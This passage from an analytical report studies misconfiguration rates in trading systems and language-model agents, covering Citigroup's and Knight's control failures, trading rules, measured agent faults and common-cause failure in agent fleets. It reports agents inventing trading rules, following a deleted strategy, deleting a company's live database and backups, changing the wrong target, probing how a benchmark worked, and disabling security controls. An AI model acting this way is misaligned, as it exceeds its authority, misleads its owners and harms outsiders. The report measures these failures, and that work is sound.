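A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The warnings came from both hard and soft blocks, and a trader can override only the soft ones. One soft block applied to any basket worth more than $100 million, but without the price feed it showed only a message that the value "cannot be found". The trader overrode all the soft warnings at once, then clicked OK on a final confirmation that correctly showed the remaining total of about $196 billion.

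| Stage | Orders stopped | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | – | – | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on the order screen | 58 | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Checks on entry to the trading algorithm | 7 | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | 242 | $163 billion | About $25 billion |

The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes later. By value, 99.7% of the basket never reached the market. But the $1.4 billion was 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. A leading European share index fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. This incident must count as a miss in the harm equation's b, however much of the order the barriers caught.

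A hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped all of it. Citigroup had used such a block on its New York desk since 2013 but had not extended it to London. London's hard block on single orders was set at $2 billion, and Citigroup cut it to $250 million three days after the error.

Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup deliberately raised the percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile. It did not review the setting again until after the error, and nobody had noticed that by 2022 the higher percentage was a mistake.

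Human monitoring also failed. The desk that normally watched for such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders while its staff called colleagues and read the news to find out why the market had dropped. Another team's monitoring system filtered out most of the alerts, and that team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

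### Earlier control failures at Citigroup

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of large British financial firms, describes several earlier problems at the same firm in its own *Final Notice* (2024). In January 2021 staff switched off a redundant check, and a software bug meant that this also switched off the control against duplicate orders. Nobody noticed until May, when a single client order turned into 1,066,493 orders, at about 600 a second. The monitoring staff received no warning because the disabled control should have sent it.

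From January 2020 to February 2021, traders in another part of the firm changed a limit on the size of price quotes about 985 times without the approval company policy required. They did not know they needed it. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit. The PRA does not report how many left it at a wrong value.

Citigroup's internal auditors also tested the controls on the desk that later made the $444 billion error. They rated 79% of 19 controls effective in 2018 and 61% of 31 in 2020. The audits may have covered different controls, so the desk did not necessarily get worse. A control that fails an audit may still stop some errors, so the 39% that failed in 2020 is not an estimate of b. But a deployer with audit results like these would have a hard time defending an assumption that its barriers miss only one dangerous error in 20.

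### What the rules require

Both firms were already subject to rules on trading controls. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. These brokers must have pre-trade controls "reasonably designed" to block an order before it leaves the firm if it would break preset credit or capital limits, looks wrong in price or size, or seems to be a duplicate. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and did not notice that this differed from the required certification.

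The EU's technical standard on algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, is more detailed. Britain kept it after leaving the EU. The text, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), sets requirements for each stage of an algorithm's use:

- Before deployment, the firm tests the algorithm away from its live systems and sets limits on the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it may build up, and the number of shares and exchanges it may trade on.
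- Before any material change to the live system, a person chosen by senior management reviews it. For changes to the software, the firm records who made the change, who approved it, when it happened and what it was.
- During trading, the firm checks orders before they go out, monitors them in real time, and must be able to cancel any or all of its unfilled orders immediately. The regulation calls this "kill functionality", and traders call it a kill switch.
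- Every year, the firm assesses its own compliance and tests its systems with twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has clarified that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all orders or any chosen group of them. A kill switch limits how long an error lasts, but it cannot reverse completed trades. Knight lost about $10 million for each minute of trading, so even a fast human response would have been expensive.

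The person responsible for stopping the trading also has to know which system or order to stop. Knight's staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted shares were coming from, because the account that held them mixed positions from several sources. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to be able to trace every order to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client. At Citigroup, the trader noticed the wrong position at 09:07 and managed to cancel the order at 09:10, after several attempts.

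ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) gives non-binding guidance on what counts as a material change to an algorithm. It suggests that firms consider retesting an algorithm after changing a risk threshold or the logic of a kill switch, and after retraining a machine-learning component, which could matter for trading agents built on language models. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

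### How often trading errors happen

After Knight's failure, the Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) reported on interviews with more than 30 firms and professionals in the industry. Out-of-control algorithms were more common than the researchers had expected. Every exchange they interviewed had seen at least one, as had two-thirds of the firms that trade with their own money and two of the four brokers that settle trades for others. One firm's fix for an out-of-control algorithm introduced a bug that caused a second incident.

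The interviews also help explain why barriers were weak. Most of the trading firms that built their own systems ran fewer pre-trade checks on some strategies, because each check slows an order down. Some brokers relied entirely on the exchange's checks, which do not stop every wrong order.

A year later, Thomas Gira, an official at the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, gave more encouraging figures. According to the industry magazine The TRADE, he said that "clearly erroneous" trades had fallen by 89% since the first half of 2008 and by 55% since the flash crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The data were unpublished.

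These percentages do not show that Rule 15c3-5 worked, because most of the decline came before the SEC adopted it. Suppose there were 100 such trades in the first half of 2008. An 89% drop leaves 11. If 11 is also 55% below the level at the time of the crash, that level was about 24. Roughly 76 of the 89 trades had therefore disappeared before the crash, which was six months before the rule was adopted. The definition of an erroneous trade was also changing. Exchanges cancelled 20,761 trades after the crash and then amended their rules on erroneous trades, as Bloomberg Law describes in *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*.

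The number of trades is a poor measure of the number of mistakes, since Knight's failure to update one server produced 4 million trades. Gira thought that errors had become fewer but that each one was "much more amplified".

More recent reviews look at controls instead of errors. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten of the trading firms it examined, but some firms had out-of-date policies or unclear procedures for testing and deployment. The FCA started with the firms' self-assessments, then requested data and met the firms to examine particular areas more closely.

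ESMA ran a similar exercise across the EU in 2024, following the 2022 crash in Nordic share prices. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that most firms had pre-trade controls, but that their implementation and governance were "not always robust".

*Market Access Rule*, FINRA's report of its 2026 findings, lists faults such as limits too loose for the firm's business, undocumented changes to limits, and entire order types that skip the checks. FINRA does not say how many firms had each fault.

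| Source | What it counts | What an error rate would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Fed | Firms that had ever seen an errant algorithm | Years of trading, and the number of algorithms and changes |
| The TRADE, citing FINRA | The percentage fall in erroneous trades | The number of mistakes behind the trades, and the number of orders or changes |
| PRA | 985 unapproved limit changes at one firm | How many of them were wrong |
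| FCA | Firms with adequate controls | Wrong orders that the controls caught and missed |
| ESMA | Whether most firms had controls | The number of firms, errors and changes |
| FINRA | Types of fault | How many firms FINRA inspected and how many had each fault |

These figures show that errant algorithms were a common experience in 2012 and that regulators still find badly set limits, but they are not enough to calculate a misconfiguration rate for automated trading.

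### Whether the rules should include an error rate

Neither Rule 15c3-5 nor RTS 6 states how many errors a firm may make. The best reason for leaving a number out is that trading errors differ so much in size. Knight's test-data mistake cost $7.5 million and its missed server cost about sixty times as much, yet each would count as one error. A hard limit on positions reduces the damage however often errors occur:

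largest loss from one error ≈ position limit × price move against the firm

Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. With a working limit of $100 million, it would have lost about $7 million at the same rate. Other traders would also have been harmed much less, because the router would have had far less time to move prices.

A permitted rate could also give firms an excuse. The SEC was able to penalise Knight for having no second check on new code without working out how many earlier installations had gone wrong. If a rule had allowed, say, one bad installation in a hundred, Knight might have argued that it was within the limit.

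However, it is hard to judge whether controls are "reasonably designed" before something goes wrong. In 2011 Knight's staff concluded that the firm complied with Rule 15c3-5. They had listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A numerical limit would not have identified the missing barrier, but it could have prompted them to look for it if the $7.5 million error had used up the firm's allowance and triggered a review of every system that sent orders.

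Without numbers, a regulator also can't tell whether firms are improving, or whether a firm with "adequate" controls lets through one wrong order in a thousand or one in a million.

The case for a permitted misconfiguration rate is strongest for the settings of the barriers, such as the order limit discussed under safety integrity levels. Citigroup's hard limits were too high or missing, and FINRA has found firms without adequate procedures for approving temporary limit increases or making sure they are reversed.

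Firms under RTS 6 already have to record material software changes, so many of them have much of the denominator for a misconfiguration rate. They would also need to log every limit change and record whether each one turned out to be wrong. If Citigroup had checked its 985 unapproved changes and found five wrong values, its measured rate would have been one in 197, and a regulator could have asked whether that was good enough.

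## Measured configuration failures in language-model agents

Trading firms keep many of the logs needed to calculate a misconfiguration rate but rarely publish them. People who build and study language-model agents have been more open, and in 2026 several groups published counts of what went wrong when agents traded, repaired servers or wrote the files that configure them. The largest record comes from DX Research Group, a lab that built two fleets of trading agents and studied its own logs.

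### The two fleets

*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the first fleet, which traded for 21 days in February and March 2026. Users put real ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, into 3,505 accounts. Each account had its own agent, which traded 12 memecoins, tokens that people buy mostly because others are buying them. Every agent used the same model, Qwen3-235B. About every five minutes the model received a new prompt and had to buy, sell or do nothing. The fleet took 7.5 million of these turns and made roughly 300,000 blockchain transactions.

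The owners set five sliders, each from 1 to 5, for trading activity, appetite for risky tokens, trade size, holding style and diversification. They could also add strategies in their own words, but they could not pick trades themselves. Software combined these settings with market data into a prompt, then checked the model's answer against hard limits, such as a maximum trade size, before sending it to the blockchain. The lab calls everything around the model the "operating layer": the controls, prompt templates, validation checks and execution software.

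Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, add a second fleet, which they followed from June to August. Users had created between 500 and 599 agents, depending on which ones the lab counts, and about a hundred were active at a time. Nearly all the active ones ran on a newer model, qwen3.7-plus. The agents traded perpetual futures, which are contracts with no end date that track an asset's price and let a trader bet more than their deposit. If losses nearly use up the deposit, the exchange closes the position by force, which is called a liquidation. Most of the accounts were paper accounts, which traded an imaginary $10,000 at live prices.

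### Faults in the shared prompt

Before launch, the lab revised the first fleet's prompt template 24 times in about three weeks and tested it on simulated users. One version gave the model a minimum share of turns on which to do nothing, with a different number for each level of the activity slider. The lab meant these numbers as loose guidance, but the model treated them as targets. Agents traded on 10.7% of turns at level 3, 12.9% at level 4 and 8.3% at level 5, the most active setting, so an owner who moved the slider from 4 to 5 would have got less trading. The lab replaced the numbers with comparative wording, and in the live event trading rose from 2.8% of turns at level 1 to 16.8% at level 5.

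The slider fault counts as a misconfiguration because the instructions had an effect their writers did not intend. Its rate depends on what counts as a setting. If each template revision is one setting, one bad template in 24 revisions would be about 4%. But if each agent's sliders count separately, the same mistake makes one slider in five unreliable across the fleet.

Invented rules are harder to classify. In the same tests, the model cited rules that did not exist, such as "Rule A", in 57% of its decisions to sell. The share fell to 3% after the lab removed wording that sounded like law, told the model that its earlier decisions were not precedents, and forbade it to make up thresholds. Making up a rule is bad judgement by the model, but changing the prompt prevented most cases, so the prompt was at least partly the cause.

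The later study reports fabrication in 13.3% of trades at the start of the live event, falling to 6.1% over three weeks, and in 41% to 54% of decisions not to trade. The 3% figure comes from testing and covers only sales, so it is not directly comparable. The live rate is the better guide to real operation. If most of the 300,000 transactions were trades, somewhere between 18,000 and 40,000 of them involved a fabrication.

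Two other faults show how much the order of information in a prompt can matter. Every trade cost 2.3% in fees. When the lab moved the sentence about fees from the eighth paragraph to the first, the share of decisions that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%, and some agents avoided trading because of them. Another version of the prompt described a token's falling price before explaining that its holders would receive compensation, and agents placed 4,938 orders to sell the token in three hours.

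### Faults in the second fleet

In the first fleet, the activity slider limited what the written strategy could do. Agents at the lowest setting traded more if the text encouraged it, but still on only 3.95% of turns. The second fleet had the same kinds of sliders, but strategy text routinely overrode the frequency slider, and agents traded far more often than the slider allowed. Barton and colleagues note that users treat the sliders as commitments, so for many owners this was probably a misconfiguration. But an owner who typed "trade constantly" and left the slider low had given contradictory instructions, and someone has to decide in advance which one counts as the intention.

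One agent ran 31 of its 32 positions under strategy text that its owner had deleted, and was still citing the text three weeks later. That is a 97% error rate per position, but all the errors came from a single deletion that failed to take effect. Calculating a rate per configuration opportunity would require counting how many times owners deleted a strategy and how many times an agent kept following it.

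A third fault disabled a barrier, the protective order that agents could attach to a new position to close it automatically if the price moved too far. In one 48-hour window, 24 of 35 new positions opened without a protective order because the system had reached a quota on such orders and did not retry. Whether this was a misconfiguration or a bug depends on whether anyone meant the quota to be that low.

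In the harm equation, those two days give a *b* of at least 69%, compared with the 5% assumed for the invented deployer. They are a poor basis for a usual figure, because the window stands out for having gone badly and all 24 failures had the same cause. When the lab recalculated past positions with protection, using a fixed stop at a 2% loss and a target at a 4% gain, the average result improved by 0.39 percentage points, mostly by preventing very large losses. The lab recommends making opening a position and protecting it a single step, so that neither can happen without the other.

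### Whether a risky setting is an error

Of 6,400 positions that closed by late July, 205 ended in liquidation. Of these, 128 (62%) belonged to agents that followed a momentum strategy, which means buying whatever has been rising, with the frequency slider at its maximum. These agents held only about 11% of all positions, and about 18% of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4% of the others. Momentum agents with a lower frequency setting had 411 positions and no liquidations.

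How many of these 700 or so positions count as misconfigured depends on what their owners intended, which can't be settled from the logs alone. Under the definition used here, a deliberate risk is a misconfiguration only if it breaks a safety rule, so if the owners chose that combination on purpose, the positions would add nothing to the error rate. If the owners wanted frequent trading and didn't know that it came with an 18% chance of liquidation, one could argue that all 700 were misconfigured, which would put the rate at 11% of positions or more.

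The risk slider raises the same problem. Moving it up one level increased an agent's leverage, the size of its bet relative to its deposit, by about 0.4 on average. But the agents did not adjust their leverage to market volatility. Median leverage was five times the deposit in both calm and volatile markets, and the share of positions that ended in liquidation rose from 0.7% in the calmest sixth to 4.3% in the most volatile sixth. An owner might reasonably have wanted high risk on a quiet day without wanting the same leverage during a crash.

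When the owner bears the loss, it makes sense to treat the setting as a choice if the control panel showed a clear warning of the danger, and as an error if it did not. The owner's intention should not matter when outsiders bear the loss, because the outsiders did not agree to the risk. A regulator would have to write a rule, such as a leverage cap that tightens as prices become more volatile, and count every position above the cap as misconfigured.

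A rule like this belongs in the software that sends the orders. The lab asked agents to work out how far the price could move before liquidation. The agents did so on 45% of the turns when they opened a position, but bet just as much as before. Positions where the agent stated this distance were liquidated 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the rest, probably because agents mentioned it more often when they were about to take a big risk.

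### What the 99.9% success figure covers

The first study reports "99.9% settlement success for policy-valid submitted transactions". The denominator includes only transactions for which the software could read the model's answer, the answer passed every policy check and the system submitted the transaction. Barton and colleagues count malformed and rejected answers separately.

Suppose a model proposes 1,000 trades, the checks reject 100, and 899 of the remaining 900 settle. Settlement success is 99.9%, although the system completed only 89.9% of the proposed trades. Leaving out the rejected trades is reasonable when measuring whether the blockchain software works, because they never reached it. But a misconfiguration rate should include them, because they are errors that the checks caught, and without them nobody can distinguish a careful agent from a careless one behind good checks.

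The numerator is also flawed because it counts any settled trade as a success, even one based on an invented rule or a deleted strategy. The 99.9% figure therefore gives almost no information about whether the agents did what their owners wanted.

A second 99.9% in the same paper has a different meaning and comes from an internal test of whether a model could put together a correct swap of one token for another. Claude 4 succeeded 87% of the time and Claude 4.6 96%. Adding the lab's prompt improvements and checks raised Claude 4.6's rate to 99.9%. This change to the operating layer cut failures from 4% to 0.1%, a bigger proportional improvement than the newer model had brought.

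### Who reported the figures and who lost the money

DX Research Group built, ran and measured the agents, and outsiders cannot inspect the second fleet's raw logs. The lab has some credibility as a critic of its own work. It reports that the second fleet lost money and did worse than ordinary traders on the same exchange, and it has retracted three of its earlier results. It also describes the settlement figure as internal and single-source.

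The paper-trading accounts make trading look safer than it is. They ignored some costs and triggered liquidations about twice as late as the real exchange would have. With real money, the liquidations would also have been larger.

The losses fell mainly on owners who had signed up for an experiment. Only 16.2% of the accounts in the first fleet finished in profit. The owners' agents traded mostly with one another, though nearly half of them once bought the same token within an hour. Paper trades cannot hurt other traders. The two studies provide evidence about how often settings go wrong, but neither estimates the harm to third parties.

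### Twenty incidents in one trading agent

*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a much smaller system and gives a fuller account of who noticed each fault. The system is a personal agent that has traded shares and options in a paper account since August 2026. Fixed code watches prices and carries out trading rules, and each night a language model (Claude Opus 5) reviews the day and suggests changes to those rules. Zhang, who built and operates the system, lists 20 incidents and defects. An adversarial review, in which an independent reviewer tried to break each change before it went live, caught 13. One is a design decision that the agent may never widen its own authority, and the other six appeared in live operation.

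| Live incident | Who or what caught it | Misconfiguration? |
|---|---|---|
| All four live strategies stayed in draft status for days, so nothing monitored their stop-losses | Operator | Yes |
| The screen showed the time of an order as the time of the trade | Operator | No, a software bug |
| The system recorded an order as submitted although the broker's reply had no order number | Operator | No, a software bug |
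| A program that the system relied on disappeared, and attempts to close options failed for 2.5 hours | Code | Depends on why it disappeared |
| A price feed sent an unusable value | Code | No, bad data |
| The model produced an analysis that the software could not read | Code | No, a model failure |

Code caught the faults that produced an obvious error, and the operator had to find the ones that looked normal on screen. Every page displayed the draft strategies as if they were working. Zhang's remedy was a permanent "not monitored" label, which should shorten the time the error lasts but does not prevent it.

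The agent itself found another misconfiguration during the nightly review. A strategy file capped a position's share of the account at 12, meaning 12%, but the system stored shares as fractions, so the cap allowed 1,200%. The safety checks accepted the cap because 12 was a valid number. The agent suggested a correction, and the operator approved it.

Zhang also compared two ways of approving the agent's changes. For the first two and a half weeks, the operator had to approve each one, and accepted four and rejected two after a median wait of 8.8 hours. For the next five weeks, changes took effect within about two minutes if they passed the automatic checks. All 56 passed. They added 19 trading rules, 11 of which the operator removed after a median of eight days.

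If every removal corrected an error, 58% of the new rules were wrong. Zhang warns that the operator may have removed some rules while reorganising a strategy for other reasons, so 58% may overstate the error rate. The eight days are more useful for judging exposure, because these rules could trigger trades for about a week, whereas a rule that a person rejects beforehand never takes effect. The study covers one operator and one paper account over less than eight weeks, so it cannot show which arrangement is safer.

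### Measuring reliability in general

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve metrics for agents, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models, with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash among the newest. The agents did each of 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks five times.

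The measure of consistent outcomes, for one task, is

**C = (2p − 1)²**

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because both are predictable. Success in four runs out of five gives only 0.36. Scores were low for every model, so an agent that passes a test once may well fail it the next time. A deployer should therefore repeat each test before trusting a configuration.

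Robustness to wording is the success rate with reworded instructions divided by the success rate with the original ones, capped at 1. If an agent completes 80% of tasks and a paraphrase reduces that to 72%, the score is 0.9. Most models performed well with broken tools and altered data formats, but many did noticeably worse when the same request was reworded. This metric is the most relevant to misconfiguration because if two instructions with the same meaning produce different behaviour, a reviewer can approve a prompt without knowing how the agent will act on it, as happened with the fee sentence.

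The safety score is

**S = 1 − chance of breaking a rule × average severity when a rule is broken**

The score weights a low-severity violation at 0.25, a medium one at 0.5 and a high one at 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of their overall average because averaging would hide rare disasters. But the score itself can also hide them, because an agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks. Newer models committed fewer violations, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

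Overall, reliability improved only a little over 24 months of model releases, while success rates rose much faster. However, the study covers only two sets of tasks, and another language model judged the safety violations. The study measures how correctly configured agents behave, so it can help a deployer choose a model but not estimate a misconfiguration rate. The recommendation that agents acting without human approval should meet stricter thresholds still applies.

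### Agents that write infrastructure settings

Companies increasingly define their servers, networks and permissions in text files, a practice called infrastructure as code. When an agent writes such a file, researchers can inspect each setting it chose.

In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) collected 349,156 proposed changes to infrastructure-as-code files on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched 2,645 changes by agents such as Claude Code and Copilot with changes by people to the same projects at about the same time. They then checked both groups for six warning signs of waste or poor organisation, such as an oversized server or a whole system defined in one file. Agents introduced at least one of these signs in 10.4% of their changes, and people did so in 10.3% of theirs.

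A warning sign is not necessarily an error, because the project may need a large server. The human group consists of changes with no trace of an agent, but some authors may have used AI and removed the evidence. That would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) had twelve model configurations, including versions of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, write files for 100 scenarios, and used three scanners to check these and 634 files written by people. Among files of similar size, the models' files had 3.21 to 3.87 times as many security warnings per resource (a server or a storage bucket, for example) as the people's files.

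About half of the scenarios included a request for something insecure, such as an open port, and a model that follows such a request has not misconfigured anything. With those scenarios excluded, the models still had 2.4 to 4.2 times as many warnings, depending on the model and on who classified the scenarios. The gap was widest for files with a single resource, which a busy reviewer is most likely to approve without checking closely. Even the best models' files passed a basic validity check only about a third of the time, so many of the insecure files could not have been deployed as written.

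The two studies are compatible. The models Shaw tested answered a single request outside any project, while the agents on GitHub worked in existing projects, usually with someone directing them. The studies also measured different faults, and an agent that organises its files as well as a person does can still leave a port open.

### Agents that change running systems

Agents that work directly on live systems can do damage before anyone reviews a file. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, mention PocketOS, whose agent was reportedly working on a test environment when it deleted the company's live database and backups. The deletion disrupted car-rental businesses that relied on the system, so this is one of the few cases here with clear harm to outsiders.

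The experiment used 69 routine jobs, such as deleting an old code branch, each worded in 32 ways. Some versions left out which object the user meant, what to do with it, or how much damage a mistake could do. Across five combinations of agent and model, agents changed the wrong object or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Vague descriptions of the target caused most of the wrong-target errors, and agents were barely more hesitant when there were signs that a mistake would be serious.

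Only one of the 32 versions was fully specific, and the agents could not fall back on a permission prompt, so the experiment overstates how often this would happen in ordinary work. It does show that a vague instruction can cause harm. A deployer could treat any destructive instruction without a named target as a misconfiguration and have software reject it.

Repairs are another source of wrong settings. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang et al., 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 jobs on real machines. The best, Claude Code with Fable 5, completed 77.8% of its attempts perfectly. Across all 18, the repaired services passed 91.5% of the checks on whether they worked, but 80.9% of the checks on whether the repair would last, for example through a restart. A restart can undo a repair if the agent changed a setting on the running system without saving it. The agents passed 38.9% of the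 checks on cleaning up afterwards, though all of those checks came from two jobs.

Gao and colleagues also looked for dangerous commands and flagged 27 out of 16,511. Of those, 22 were attempts to find out how the test worked. The other five, about one command in 3,300, deleted live data or switched off a security control. The true rate could be higher because the records do not show that anyone reviewed every command.

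*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on repairing 20 faults in live applications without losing data or exceeding their permissions. The repairs had to survive a restart or a repeat of the fault. The best of ten configurations succeeded 64.3% of the time. The paper also cites a database benchmark in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults, while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%. Many of the failures were wrong diagnoses, so a failed repair does not always leave a wrong setting behind.

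### The rates that the evidence supports

| What the researchers counted | Rate | Unit | Models or agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication in live trading | 13.3%, falling to 6.1% | Trade | Qwen3-235B |
| Missing protective orders in one bad 48-hour window | 69% | New position | Mostly qwen3.7-plus |
| Warning signs of waste or poor organisation | 10.4% (people: 10.3%) | Proposed change | Several coding agents, 2025–26 |
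| Wrong target or excessive action, mostly with vague instructions | 55.8% to 67.8% | Run in which the agent acted | Five combinations of agent and model |
| Repairs that would not last | 19.1% | Durability check | 18 combinations, including Fable 5 |
| Destructive or security-disabling commands | At least 1 in 3,300 | Command | The same 18 |

None of these figures is the misconfiguration rate *m* in the harm equation. The 10.4% has the closest denominator, since each proposed change is a configuration opportunity, but it covers warning signs rather than confirmed errors and was measured before review. The lowest figure in the table is per command, and an agent may issue dozens of commands in one job. These figures don't support a claim of one wrong setting in 200, the rate assumed for the invented deployer. A deployer making that claim would need to measure its own agents, and to repeat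 the measurements whenever it changed the model or the prompt.

Such measurements are possible. The first fleet stored every slider value and written strategy on a public blockchain, and the lab kept the prompt each one produced. The lab could count owners' setting changes, check a random sample of the resulting prompts against what the owners had entered, and publish the number of wrong settings per change.

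## Why correlated errors require a tighter limit

The misconfiguration rates so far are all averages, which don't show whether errors happen one at a time or all at once, and that difference matters greatly to the people harmed. A payment company can quickly help one customer whose account an agent has frozen, but a thousand accounts frozen on the same morning could overwhelm its staff and empty its compensation fund.

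Suppose a deployer has 1,000 agents, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error each day. The fleet averages one error a day. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more on the same day is about 1 in 10 million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each agent's error probability comes from a template that all 1,000 share. On one day in 10,000 the template is wrong and every agent fails. On the other days, each agent has a 9 in 10,000 chance of an error of its own. The average does not change:

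1,000 × 0.0009 + 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1

| | All errors independent | A tenth from a shared template |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no errors | 37% | 41% |
| Chance of ten or more errors in a day | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |

About once in 27 years, all the agents in the fleet with the shared template fail together. That fleet may still look like the safer of the two because it has slightly more days without errors. A frequency-number curve would show the joint failures, but a limit on the average rate would not distinguish the two fleets.

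### The beta factor

Engineers call the failure of several agents or barriers at once, for one shared reason, a common-cause failure. The simplest way to calculate its effect is the beta-factor model, which the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming proposed in 1975. It splits the failure probability p into a shared part and an individual part:

p = βp + (1 − β)p

β is the fraction of the failure probability that comes from causes that hit everything at once. In the example it is 0.1.

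Fleming's model was meant for backup safety equipment, where common causes do the most damage to a calculation. Suppose two checkers each miss 1% of dangerous errors. If they fail independently, both miss the same error once in 10,000 times. With β at 0.1, the chance that both miss it is:

βp + [(1 − β)p]² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

That is about 1 in 925, eleven times worse. A third checker would improve it only to 1 in 1,000, because adding checkers doesn't reduce the shared part.

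AI reviewers that share a model are likely to have a high β. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank with five fraud-detection agents, all adapted from one base model. A new scam uses wording that the base model misreads, so all five miss it, and their agreement makes the transactions look safe. Buying models from different companies helps less than it seems to, because those models often have similar designs and overlapping training data.

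*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a study in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair of forecasters is equally correlated, the correlation is about 0.68, and even a thousand such forecasters would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent ones.

Engineers estimate β in two main ways. One is to divide the number of devices that failed from shared causes by the total that failed. If 18 devices failed alone and one event disabled two more, β is 2 ÷ 20, or 10%. The other is to use a checklist in Part 6 of IEC 61508. The analyst scores factors such as how well the designers separated the devices, whether they used different technologies, and how well trained the staff are. The total score converts to a β between 0.5% and 10%.

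Neither method suits agents very well. IEC wrote the checklist for electronic equipment, so its percentages may mean little for agents that share a prompt. The counting method misses causes that are rare but severe. In 1,000 days, the fleet in the example would produce about 900 individual errors and have a 90% chance of no shared failure, in which case the deployer would estimate β at zero.

A deployer can get a better estimate by listing what its agents share and working out how often each item goes wrong. Suppose it changes the template 12 times a year and one change in 200 is wrong, which makes 0.06 bad templates a year. If each lasts a day, β is about 16%. If the deployer first releases each change to ten agents, and this catches nine in ten bad templates, β falls to about 1.6%.

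The model also assumes that a shared cause affects every agent, but many shared causes affect only some. For example, the prompt fault that reduced trading by the most active agents affected only agents whose owners had chosen the top setting. A deployer should therefore calculate a separate β for each group of agents that share a possible cause of error.

### How much tighter the limit should be

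Suppose a regulator will tolerate a fleet-wide failure on no more than a fraction F of days. Since the chance of one is βp, the limit on each agent's error probability is:

p ≤ F ÷ β

If F is 1 in 100,000 (about once in 274 years) and β is 0.1, p can be at most 1 in 10,000. This limit is ten times stricter than the 1 in 1,000 that seemed adequate on average.

Applying the stricter limit to every setting would waste effort, since nine errors in ten come from individual settings that cannot cause a fleet-wide failure. The regulator could leave those settings at about 1 in 1,000 and require the template to be wrong on no more than one day in 100,000. The deployer with 0.06 bad templates a year would miss this limit even with the trial release, which reduces fleet-wide failures to one every 167 years. That deployer would need to change the template less often or check it better.

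### Herding in the first trading fleet

Agents that share a model and a prompt template can act very similarly, as the first DX Research Group fleet shows. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought a token called FEET within one hour, and purchases peaked at 441 a minute. Over the 21 days, Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 sell cascades, in which at least ten agents sold the same token within ten minutes. The largest had 438 sales, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds.

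The agents' portfolios also grew more alike. Barton and colleagues measured the overlap between two portfolios as the number of tokens both agents held divided by the number at least one of them held. The average overlap rose from 0.304 to 0.473. For comparison, two agents with four tokens each would score 0.33 if they shared two and 0.6 if they shared three.

Some of this would have happened without a shared fault. If half of the fleet's roughly 300,000 transactions were sales, spread evenly over its 12 tokens and 21 days, each token would have had about four sales every ten minutes, so ten is not a very high threshold for a cascade. Human traders also chase rising prices, and these agents all saw the same market data. They did not communicate, but each purchase raised the trading volume the others saw next.

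Barton and colleagues think the shared prompt, model and market data probably made the cascades larger, but they do not attribute the cascades to one cause. The lab would have needed a comparison group with a different model or template to separate these effects. Buying FEET was also not necessarily an error, since many owners may have wanted their agents to follow a trend. The herding figures therefore cannot provide a value for β.

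The fleet's agents also did not all trade in the same direction. 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute windows when agents were both buying and selling the same token. Barton and colleagues attribute this to the owners' different settings and strategies. But a window with 400 purchases and one sale would count as two-sided, so this figure does not rule out herding.

The second fleet provides better evidence for the effect of shared configuration. Its agents saw a list of the three tokens that had risen most, and they picked the third-ranked token 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which the list left out. A display setting that few owners would have thought about was influencing choices across the whole fleet. The pre-launch prompt that set off mass selling of one token is an even clearer case of a common-cause failure.

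### Common models and financial stability

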